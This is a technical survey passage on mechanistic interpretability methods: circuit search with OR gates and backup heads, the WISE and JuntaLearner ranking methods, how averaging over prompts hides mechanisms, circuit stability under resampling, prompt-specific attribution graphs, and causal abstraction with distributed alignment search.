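Tests on eight other models from six families provide more independent evidence. Adding the heads selected with this method made circuits more complete than adding the same number of random heads. But someone always has to supply the primary set.

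### OR gates in circuit search

Overdetermination causes a different failure in circuit search. ACDC keeps only one input to an OR gate, and edge attribution patching can miss both. Requiring sparsity makes this worse, because a circuit with one path is smaller and just as faithful.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), try to recover both paths by searching in two directions, by noising and by denoising. They label each edge according to which search found it, using ADDER for inputs that each contribute separately:

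| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | AND |
| no | yes | OR |
| yes | yes | ADDER |

They added the second direction to ACDC, edge attribution patching and a mask-learning method, and tested all three on IOI, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task in GPT-2 small. With equal numbers of edges, removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing one found by noising alone, while faithfulness stayed about the same. The circuits also varied less between runs. On IOI with 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two circuits differed fell by about 22 for ACDC and about 90 for the mask-learning method.

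In the recovered IOI circuit, OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. Removing one edge of an OR gate changed the output little. This looks like the overdetermination that Mueller said nobody had demonstrated, though in a small model. Denoising can reveal a redundant path only if that path already carried a signal in the clean run, so it would miss a completely inactive backup. The IOI backups that resemble name movers rank well by denoising because they are already partly active.

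The labels depend on the two searches being equally strict. If noising keeps many more edges than denoising, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges, so Chen and colleagues give both circuits the same number of edges. Their scheme leaves out relationships such as exclusive-or, where the output is on when exactly one input is on.

### Averaging over sets and witnesses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine the two remedies, changing sets of components and pinning witnesses, in the witness-integrated set effect (WISE). It doesn't require us to know the primary components or the backups in advance. Each measurement patches a set *M*, pins a set *W* of later components at their clean values, and lets everything else recompute:

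$$\text{noising}_{M;W} = Y(x) - Y(x,\, M(x'),\, W(x))$$

$$\text{WISE} = \mathbb{E}_{M,W}\big[\text{noising}_{M;W}\big]$$

The denoising version starts from the counterfactual prompt and holds the witnesses at their values on that prompt. Halpern and Pearl ask whether any suitable witness set exists, but checking this would take an impractical number of runs. WISE replaces this yes-or-no question with an average over witness sets, so the score depends on how we choose the sets.

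To score a component, we draw random sets of components, all the same size, and subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it. The sizes must match because larger sets usually do more damage, whatever they contain.

An example shows what sets and witnesses each contribute. Suppose a primary component *P* adds 1 to the output, and a backup component *B* adds nothing until we patch *P*, when it restores 0.7. A third component, *N*, does nothing.

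| Set patched | Effect if *B* can respond | Effect if *B* is a witness |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | 0.3 | 1 |
| *B* | 0 | 0 |
| *N* | 0 | 0 |
| *P*, *B* | 1 | 1 (*B* patched) |
| *P*, *N* | 0.3 | 1 |
| *B*, *N* | 0 | 0 |

Patching one component at a time can't distinguish *B* from *N*. If we average the scores over sets of one and two, with *B* free to respond, we get 0.475 for *P*, 0.025 for *B* and −0.5 for *N*, so testing pairs distinguishes the backup, *B*, from *N*. Only the order of the scores matters, and a component with no role needn't score zero. If we pin *B* whenever we aren't patching it, the primary, *P*, gets full credit with a score of 1, but *B* and *N* both score −0.5, so we again can't tell them apart.

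In the IOI circuit, pinning has the intended effect on the primary name movers, raising their score from 0.14 without witnesses to 1.16 with them. The backup name movers' score as a group falls from 0.74 to 0.60. The ranking with witnesses agrees with the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned by hand, but this is a single example on a circuit whose backups were already known.

### How JuntaLearner ranks components

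Estimating WISE by random sampling requires many sets for every component, which is too slow for large models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead train a ranking with JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. Its default version works by noising, with attention heads as the candidates:

1. Give every head an inclusion score, starting at 0.
2. Take a batch of prompt pairs. Draw several sets of *k* heads by adding random noise to the scores and keeping the *k* highest.
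3. For each set, choose a fixed fraction of the later heads at random as witnesses. The fraction can be zero.
4. Patch each set, pin its witnesses and measure the effect. Then use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make the effect larger. The forward pass patches or leaves each head completely, and the backward pass uses a smooth approximation of that choice.
5. Reduce *k* once the leading heads stop changing, or after a fixed number of steps, and continue.

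On GPT-2 small, *k* falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1. Large sets reveal effects that appear only when we patch several heads together, and small sets then help separate the important heads from the rest of their set.

The final inclusion scores rank heads poorly because the optimiser adjusts the size of each head's updates, which hides differences in effect size. JuntaLearner instead adds up each head's gradients over the whole run, after rescaling each step and limiting unusually large values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe these adjustments as engineering choices that don't follow from WISE. Training also searches for sets with a large effect and never calculates the WISE average, so the theory motivates the ranking but doesn't guarantee it.

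### Necessity and task specificity

A high circuit faithfulness doesn't show that the model needs the circuit, because backups elsewhere might replace it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore add a measure of necessity called kill:

$$\text{kill}(C) = \frac{Y_{\varnothing} - Y_{C}}{Y_{\varnothing} - Y_{\text{all}}}$$

Here *Y*∅ is the average output of the intact model, *Y*_C the average with the circuit noised, and *Y*_all the average with every candidate noised. In the IOI results given earlier, noising the 26-head circuit lowers the average output by 4.75 and noising all 144 heads lowers it by 3.68, so kill is about 1.29. The summary scores cap kill at 1.

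A circuit could also score well on kill because it contains heads that many tasks use. A second measure, net, therefore subtracts the average damage to the model's other tasks from kill. If removing a circuit gives a kill of 0.8 on its own task and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 on four others, the negative value counts as 0 and net is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Both measures, like faithfulness, are averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so rankings whose smallest circuits already work score higher.

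The main experiments cover IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repetition of a random word sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These are averages over the fifteen combinations, with 1 as the best possible score:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
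| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The tuned results are optimistic, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the best of 24 to 76 settings for each combination, separately for each measure. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performs almost the same as exact noising of single heads, which ignores interactions between heads. Its clearer advantage is speed on the largest model. On the slowest Llama task, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact noising took 97, because the compute JuntaLearner needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact noising.

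JuntaLearner's standard settings scored higher than Matryoshka Attribution on kill in 12 of the 15 combinations and on net in 13, but lower on faithfulness in 8. This fits how the methods train, since JuntaLearner patches the circuit, as kill does, and Matryoshka Attribution patches everything else, as faithfulness does. EAP-IG shows why net is useful. On Qwen3, it matched the strongest methods on kill in four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative in three because it kept choosing the same heads for different tasks.

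### How much does pinning add?

None of the three standard settings pins any witnesses, so the main results don't test whether witnesses help. Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimated their contribution by fitting a statistical model to 572 training runs with different settings. The table shows the estimated change from pinning every eligible witness, measured in standard deviations of the estimate's own uncertainty:

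| Model | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.8 | −2.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Pinning appears to lower all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, but the changes are small and could easily be noise. On Qwen3, it lowers kill and faithfulness more clearly and may raise net. On each of the five Qwen3 tasks, the setting with the highest net score used witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they didn't test this.

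Pinning may do poorly on kill partly because training with witnesses favors heads whose removal would matter if nothing compensated, while the kill evaluation lets every backup compensate. Pinning later heads also blocks legitimate indirect effects. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by redirecting the name movers, so pinning the name movers as witnesses removes most of the S-inhibition heads' contribution along with the self-repair.

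The evidence for testing heads in sets is more consistent, but also weak. Starting with large sets and shrinking them improved all three estimated scores on all three models compared with patching single heads throughout, but none of the nine improvements reached one standard deviation.

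## When do single runs support a claim about a population of inputs?

Most of the scores in the previous sections are averages. A researcher patches a head on many prompts, averages the effects and describes the result as what the head does. Each single-run effect is exact, so uncertainty arises only when we generalize beyond the prompts tested. In philosophical terms, this generalization moves from token causation to type causation.

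### From token causes to type causes

In *Causal Bayes Nets and Token-Causation*, Gebharter and Hüttemann (2023) argue that we can build type-level graphs by abstracting from token-level facts. To do this, they keep the background conditions fixed and consider every situation of a given kind that the laws of nature allow.

1. Count one variable as a type-level cause of another if some value of the first is a token cause of some value of the second in at least one situation.
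2. For each variable, find the smallest set of its causes that screens it off from all the others. Draw arrows only from the causes in that set.

In one example, a general orders a hitman to press a button that blows up a building, and orders a backup to press it if the hitman fails. In some possible situations the explosion depends on the order, so the order is a type-level cause. But once we know who pressed the button, the order makes no further difference to the explosion, so only the two button presses get arrows to the explosion in the causal graph.

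The graph hardly depends on which theory of token causation is right, because the first step requires so little. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first, neither throw is a cause under the simple counterfactual test, but Suzy's is a cause under a theory based on physical processes. The two theories agree about situations in which only Suzy or only Billy throws, so they produce the same type-level arrows.

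The procedure assumes that causes never run in a circle and that something could always disrupt them. It also needs three conditions on how values are distributed across situations:

- Ordering uniqueness: each variable has only one smallest screening-off set.
- Markov distribution: the resulting graph satisfies the causal Markov condition.
- Difference-making: a direct token cause in any situation also produces a statistical dependence, at least for some values of the effect's other causes.

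Networks violate the first condition because their activations are exact functions of one another, so several sets can screen off a variable equally well. We can replace the second step with pinning. The first step still works, but almost every component qualifies as a cause of the output, so to make a useful claim about a circuit we also have to report how large the effects are and how often they occur.

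Going in the other direction, from the type to the token, is harder. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are 1 when Suzy and Billy throw, the bottle's state is

$$X_3 = X_1 + X_2 - X_1X_2$$

whether Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does, or they arrive together. Gebharter and Hüttemann conclude that no method can recover the token causes from this equation and the values of its variables. One objection is that the equation is wrong for the case, but the bottle does break exactly when at least one person throws. Another is that we could add variables for which rock hits, as Halpern and Pearl do. They accept that this can work, but reply that we have to know the details of the single case to choose the right variables. Their reply has less force for networks, where we can record every activation in the run. Even so, a graph of the population doesn't tell us which of its routes a particular prompt used.

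### What an average can hide

Suppose we measure the noising effects of four heads on IOI prompts. In half the prompts, the correct name comes first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), and in the other half it comes second ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to").

| Head | Effect if the answer comes first | Effect if it comes second | Average | Standard deviation | Average size |
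|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Selective | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opposed | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The steady and selective heads have the same average effect, although the selective head never has an effect of 0.5 on any prompt. The opposed head might raise the logit of whichever name comes first, which helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the rest. Its average effect is zero, so a search based on averages would discard it along with the idle head. Difference-making can fail in the same way, because a real token cause makes no difference on average if we leave the order of the names out of the model.

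Ignoring signs and averaging the size of each effect recovers the opposed head, but doesn't distinguish the steady head from the selective one. The average and standard deviation together separate all four. They still don't reveal what the variation depends on, because a head whose effects were spread smoothly around 0.5 could have the same two values as the selective head. To find out, we can split the prompts by a feature *z* and divide the variance *e* of the effect into two parts:

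$$\operatorname{Var}(e) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[e \mid z]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(e \mid z)\big]$$

For the selective head, the variance is 0.25. If *z* is the order of the names, all of this variance lies between the two groups, so the order explains it completely. However, this works only if we think of the right feature to use as *z*.

Averages can also make separate mechanisms look like one. Suppose a second selective head has an effect of 1 only when the answer comes second. Both heads average 0.5, so an averaged graph would show them as if they worked together, although they never act on the same prompt. The correlation of −1 between their effects across prompts would reveal that they act separately. An averaged graph can also omit rarely used components. A head with an effect of 1 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, so a threshold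 of 0.2 would remove it.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026), in *From Type to Token*, make a similar point about people. They distinguish the average effect of a treatment, the average among people who share certain features, and the effect on one individual *q*:

$$\tau_q = Y_q(1) - Y_q(0)$$

They argue that as outcomes become more varied, even the average among similar people stops representing anyone, and only the individual effect remains meaningful. They describe the limit of infinite variance, but two possible values are enough, as with the selective head. In a network, we can measure τ for every prompt, so reporting only the average discards information we already have.

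### Why the prompts are part of the claim

A population-level effect is an average over some distribution, so it has no value until we specify that distribution. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score of a component *e* over pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[S(e, x, x')\big]$$

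Here *S* is the component's effect on one pair, and 𝒟 describes how we choose the clean and counterfactual prompts. Changing the counterfactuals changes the quantity we are estimating, even if the clean prompts stay the same. For example, as we saw earlier, the noising effects of the IOI induction heads depend on whether the counterfactual prompt repeats a name.

Méloux and colleagues also created counterfactuals by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's prompt embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, so a component that carries small deviations in the input may not carry large ones. The overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

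An effect is transportable if we can use measurements from one population to predict it in another. The weights are the same for every prompt, which removes one source of change that medical researchers have to consider. If *z* includes every feature that alters the effect, we can reweight the averages for each kind of prompt by how common that kind is in the new population:

$$\mu_e^{\text{new}} = \sum_z P^{\text{new}}(z)\; \mathbb{E}[e \mid z]$$

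Suppose the correct name comes first in 90% of the new prompts. The steady head still averages 0.5, the selective head now averages 0.9, and the opposed head goes from 0 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The original search would have discarded the opposed head, which is now one of the most important.

This calculation requires the effect within each kind of prompt, the output measure, and the rule for making counterfactuals to stay the same. The original data must also contain every kind of prompt in the new population. If we had tested only prompts in which the answer comes first, we would have no evidence about the others, however many prompts we used. The hardest condition to check is that the effect stays the same, because a feature that never varied in the original prompts might change it. Gebharter and Hüttemann would call such a feature one of the fixed background conditions.

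### Do circuits survive resampling?

Méloux and colleagues cite early work, including Miller and colleagues (2024), as evidence that the choice of perturbation can change experimental results. Their own study separates several sources of variation.

In GPT-2 small, the effect of every edge was measured exactly on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. This falls between the steady head, whose standard deviation is zero, and the selective head, whose standard deviation equals its average. When the same effects were estimated with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

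An average can be reliable despite such variation. If the standard deviation is half the average, the standard error is 5% of the average with 100 prompts and 1.6% with 1,000. But a circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out, so small errors in the scores can change the circuit considerably if many edges score near the threshold.

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on circuits across three tasks (IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than) and three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version). They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured how often each circuit's answer differed from the model's.

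| Source of the new data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 100 edges share about 72 edges if their index is 0.561, and about 88 if it is 0.79. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while sampling makes individual edges fluctuate. However, sampling should affect newly generated datasets about as much as resampled ones of the same size, so the gap between the first two rows needs another explanation, perhaps a difference in dataset size. The third row also omits subject-verb agreement, which had no paraphrases.

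The choice of method made an even larger difference. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven versions of edge attribution patching produced IOI circuits with between 3 and 12 edges, and some of them hardly overlapped. But each circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are poor evidence about whether the model's own mechanism varies. The results on the greater-than task are more informative. Two circuits with errors of about 20% had a Jaccard index of only 0.086. However, the index could not have exceeded 0.36, because one circuit had 10 edges and the other had 28.

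Some of the instability comes from the estimator and can be reduced. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests CEAP, an alternative to EAP-IG, on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. Under resampling, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares real circuits with random ones of the same size in one model on one task. The real circuits scored 0.27 on its instability measure and the random ones 0.42, so the search finds recurring structure, but the margin is modest.

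Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that their measure counts every edge equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its less important edges keep changing.

### Changes of format and task

Resampling can't show whether a dataset mixes several mechanisms, because every sample will contain the same mixture. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads which item is in which box (say, a key in box D and a rose in box C) and must then name the item in one of them. They used EAP-IG to find circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured each circuit's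 faithfulness on both tasks.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed dataset worked on both tasks, although neither separate circuit did. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore no evidence that its prompts share a mechanism.

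Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They built 32 variants that changed the complexity, syntax or subject matter of the prompts, such as IOI with three people instead of two. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a failure if the circuit did worse on those 200 prompts than the circuit found for that other variant, by more than the estimated noise. The table combines results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

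| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the total is weak evidence about tasks in general. Completing repeated sequences showed no failures. A one-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes the other. In one Llama example, a circuit found mostly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the reverse failed.

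The largest drop in faithfulness they highlight came from changing which item the prompt asked about. A Qwen circuit found on prompts about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Faithfulness and edge overlap both fell gradually as the positions moved further apart, which looks more like a shifting mix of components than a switch between two separate mechanisms. Because each circuit keeps only 5% of the edges, a circuit can also fail to transfer when two variants use the same edges but with different rankings.

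A test of one component can be more direct. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses puzzles in which Gemma-2-27B has to infer an unstated country. Given examples such as "Sydney, Canberra", the model should complete "Oshawa" with "Ottawa". The paper inserts the output of two heads in layer 24 from prompts that link universities to telephone codes into prompts that link cities to capitals. If these heads represent the country, the model should name the capital of the country implied by the university prompt.

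The inserted capital ranked among the top ten candidates in at least 73% of cases and first in more than 40%. Without the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The two prompt types differ in both question and answer format, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular wording. The result covers only geography puzzles, and the 2-billion-parameter version of the model had a weaker and noisier form of the circuit.

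### Graphs for one prompt

We could avoid averaging by making a separate graph for each prompt. The best-known examples are the attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in 2025. To make one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of more interpretable features. The graph shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. It takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to a particular word.

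Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, concentrate on exactly this question. Their method, ACC++, needs one forward pass and no counterfactual prompt. A head's attention score between position *d* and an earlier position *s* depends on the residual stream at both, and splits into a sum over pairs of directions **u** and **v**:

$$A'_{ds} = \sum_k (\mathbf{x}^d \cdot \mathbf{u}_k)\,\sigma_k\,(\mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}^s)$$

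The strengths σ and the directions come from the head's weights. ACC++ uses them as follows.

1. Start with a head that directly affects the answer, and a pair of positions between which it attends.
2. Split the residual stream at those positions into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output along the head's directions.
3. Rank the resulting pieces by their estimated effect on the attention weight. Remove them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold.
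4. Draw an edge for each removed piece, and repeat the process for the earlier heads that produced them.

On IOI, the graphs for GPT-2 small had 85 components and 154 edges on average. Edges are selected for their effect on attention, so we need a further test to know whether they matter for the answer. Franco and colleagues ablated some of the selected signals and often found a measurable effect on the task.

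A single graph of this kind supports only a single-run claim. The selective head from the earlier example would appear in the graph for one prompt but not in the graph for another, and we couldn't determine from either graph alone how often it appears. With graphs for many prompts, we can count how many include it.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for 1,000 prompts in each of six tasks, using five models. For each prompt *i*, they took the top 10% of components as its circuit *C*ᵢ. They then defined a task's circuit *S*_P as the components that appeared in at least a proportion *P* of the prompts, and measured how much of each prompt's circuit it covered:

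$$\text{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If having an effect on a prompt is enough to put a component in that prompt's circuit, the steady head is in *S*_P at every value of *P*, while the selective head drops out once *P* exceeds 50%. Median reuse with EAP-IG was 88.6% at *P* = 50%. Average reuse was only 38.5% when a component had to appear in every prompt's circuit. For single MLP neurons, median reuse was only 3.9% even at *P* = 50%.

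High reuse does not establish that the model solves every prompt in a task the same way. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. In the two Gemma models, MLPs made up more than 93% of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLPs, and a circuit with 10% of its components has about 23, so circuits for different tasks have to share many of the same MLPs. The neuron-level circuits were much more specific to their tasks, although few neurons recurred between prompts.

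### Grouping prompts by mechanism

We can look for groups of prompts that use similar components, a middle option between one graph per prompt and one per dataset. Franco and colleagues found that their IOI graphs fell into well-defined clusters. The clusters depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, much as in the selective head example. In Pythia-160M, they depended on smaller differences in wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and runs its search separately for each template.

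Rai and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't need the groups in advance:

1. Calculate EAP-IG scores for every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

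On mixtures of different tasks, no cluster contained prompts from more than one task. Differences within a task were harder to find. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, the clusters largely separated the variants. In four of these cases, the clusters' circuits also worked on clearly different variants, and a fifth showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups of prompts produced a similar division in two of the seven cases.

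For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also gave the algorithm the correct number of groups, because its automatic estimate was too high. Rai and colleagues therefore treat a cluster as a hypothesis about a mechanism, to be tested by checking which prompts its circuit explains. Errors in the attribution scores also affect the clusters, and these scores vary more between prompts than the exact effects.

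### Matching positions between prompts

To average over prompts, we need to know which parts of them correspond. The tenth token might be a name in one prompt and a verb in another, so researchers usually match positions by role. For IOI, the roles could be the first name, the second name, the repeated name and the final word. If a name consists of several tokens, we can combine their scores or treat the first and last tokens separately.

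Giving each head one score for all positions is simpler, but can hide the head's effect. Suppose a head has an effect of 1 at the repeated name and none at the other 13 positions. Its average effect per position is 0.07, and would be half that in a prompt twice as long. Adding the effects instead removes the dependence on length, but effects of 1 at the repeated name and −1 at the final word would cancel.

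Merging positions can also create false paths. Suppose head A affects head B at the word "went", while head B affects head C only through what it writes at the final word. A graph without positions contains the path A → B → C, even if A's effect on B never reaches C. Using a separate node for each role would avoid this, but it multiplies the number of possible edges and requires someone to define the roles.

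Matching by role also assumes that the network processes a role the same way wherever it occurs. Qwen's circuits for entity binding are a counterexample. The item the prompt asks about has the same role whether it comes first or eighth, but the circuit for one position works poorly for the other.

### Changes of language and modality

Whether a mechanism carries over to other inputs can depend on whether we compare its components, the signals between them, or their functions. Franco and colleagues ran IOI in four languages and found that the models reused components, but that the signals between those components were often specific to one language. The graphs were more alike for more closely related languages. Rai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues of models that process both text and images, which found that the circuits for the two kinds of input shared few components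 but performed relatively similar functions.

Speech adds the problem of matching positions. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, a language model that accepts text and speech. They gave it factual prompts such as "The capital of Italy is" as text or synthesised speech. They added noise to the subject ("Italy"), restored one internal state at a time to its clean value, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

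To average over prompts, the researchers sorted text positions into six roles: the first, middle and last parts of the subject, the first token after it, later tokens, and the end of the prompt. SpiritLM converts speech into a sequence of short audio units, so they used an alignment algorithm to find which units corresponded to each text token, then grouped the speech results by the same six roles.

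For written prompts, the pattern was almost identical to that of the text-only model SpiritLM is based on. Restoring early states at the subject or late states at the end of the prompt had strong effects. For spoken prompts, the effects averaged over 754 examples were much smaller and more spread out, with only a faint effect around the subject.

Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism only partly carries over, but say they can't rule out noise or errors in the alignment. The size of the units could also matter, because restoring one audio unit would leave most of a spoken word corrupted. The measured effect could then be weak even if the model recalled the fact in the same way. We can't tell from averages alone whether the effect is weak on every spoken prompt, or strong on a few and absent from the rest.

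## Which variables should the graph contain, and can they be set to realistic values?

A single audio unit may be a poor variable for studying speech, because each word spans many units. Heads and neurons can also be poor variables, because one component may carry several kinds of information and several components may share the same kind. The four S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit have both problems, since together they pass on the repeated name and its position.

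### Neurons and directions

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons and answers "true" when *O* is positive:

$$H_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad O = H_1 + H_2 - 1.8$$

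The network always answers correctly, because *O* is 0.08 when both inputs are 1 and negative otherwise. But each neuron mixes the two inputs. The weights rotate the inputs by 20°, and rotating the neurons back separates them again:

$$Y_1 = 0.94H_1 + 0.34H_2 = x_1, \qquad Y_2 = -0.34H_1 + 0.94H_2 = x_2$$

*Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are directions in activation space, and we can pin them just as we pin neurons. The table gives the share of each input's effect on *O* that remains when we pin them.

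| Pinned variable | Remaining effect of *x*₁ | Remaining effect of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *H*₁ | 27% | 157% |
| *H*₂ | 73% | −57% |
| *Y*₁ | 0% | 100% |
| *Y*₂ | 100% | 0% |

Neither neuron screens off either input, but each direction screens off one input completely. Pinning *H*₁ increases the effect of *x*₂ because *x*₂ raises the output through *H*₂ and lowers it through *H*₁. A graph of the neurons therefore contains opposing routes, while a graph of the directions doesn't. If the rotation were 45°, the two routes from *x*₂ would cancel exactly and violate causal faithfulness in the neuron graph. The other graph would simply have no arrow from *Y*₂ to the output. (The network would no longer solve the task.)

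### Causal abstraction

We can also start from a hypothesis about the algorithm and look for variables that fit it. Causal abstraction formalises this with a high-level model, a small causal model of the hypothesised algorithm, and an alignment that assigns part of the network to each high-level variable. In an interchange intervention, we patch a high-level variable and the part of the network aligned with it, and check whether the two models' outputs agree.

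In the addition example from the Stanford AI Lab post, the high-level model adds *a* and *b* and then adds *c*. Replacing the partial sum in a run on 1, 3 and 5 with the partial sum from a run on 4, 5 and 6 changes the output from 9 to 14.

We then patch a hidden unit of the network between the same two inputs. If the later layers use the unit as the hypothesis in each row requires, the output shows which quantity it holds:

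| Quantity the unit holds | Value on 1, 3, 5 | Value on 4, 5, 6 | Output after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| *b* + *c* | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| *c* | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing the output depends on | – | – | 9 |

One pair of inputs isn't enough to choose between hypotheses, because different hypotheses sometimes predict the same output. For example, if both inputs had *c* = 5, the first and fourth rows would agree. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of interventions after which the network gives the same output as the high-level model.

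A network can solve its task perfectly and still have a low IIA. Suppose our high-level model of the two-neuron network stores each input in its own variable, and we align the first variable with *H*₁. We take the first variable's value from a run on (1, 1) and insert it into a run on (0, 1). The high-level model now has two true inputs, so it outputs "true". In the network, *O* is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is "false". If we align the variable with *Y*₁ instead, *O* is 0.08 and the network also outputs "true". The high-level algorithm was right, but the first test failed because we had chosen the wrong network variable.

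Earlier versions of the theory couldn't describe the second alignment, because they required each high-level variable to have a separate set of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* removes this restriction. Setting *Y*₁ is a hard intervention on the direction but a soft intervention on the neurons, because it changes both neurons while preserving what they carry about *x*₂. Replacing a neuron's value outright would erase everything the neuron carries.

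### Distributed alignment search

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues learn it with distributed alignment search (DAS):

1. Choose a high-level model, a layer, and the number of dimensions to give each high-level variable.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Rotate both activations with a matrix *R*, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
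3. Let the network finish the base run, and compare its output with the high-level model's output after the same interchange.
4. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and repeat with new inputs.

If *D* is a matrix that selects the chosen coordinates, the patched activation in step 2 is

$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

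A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced it and applied it to Alpaca, a language model.

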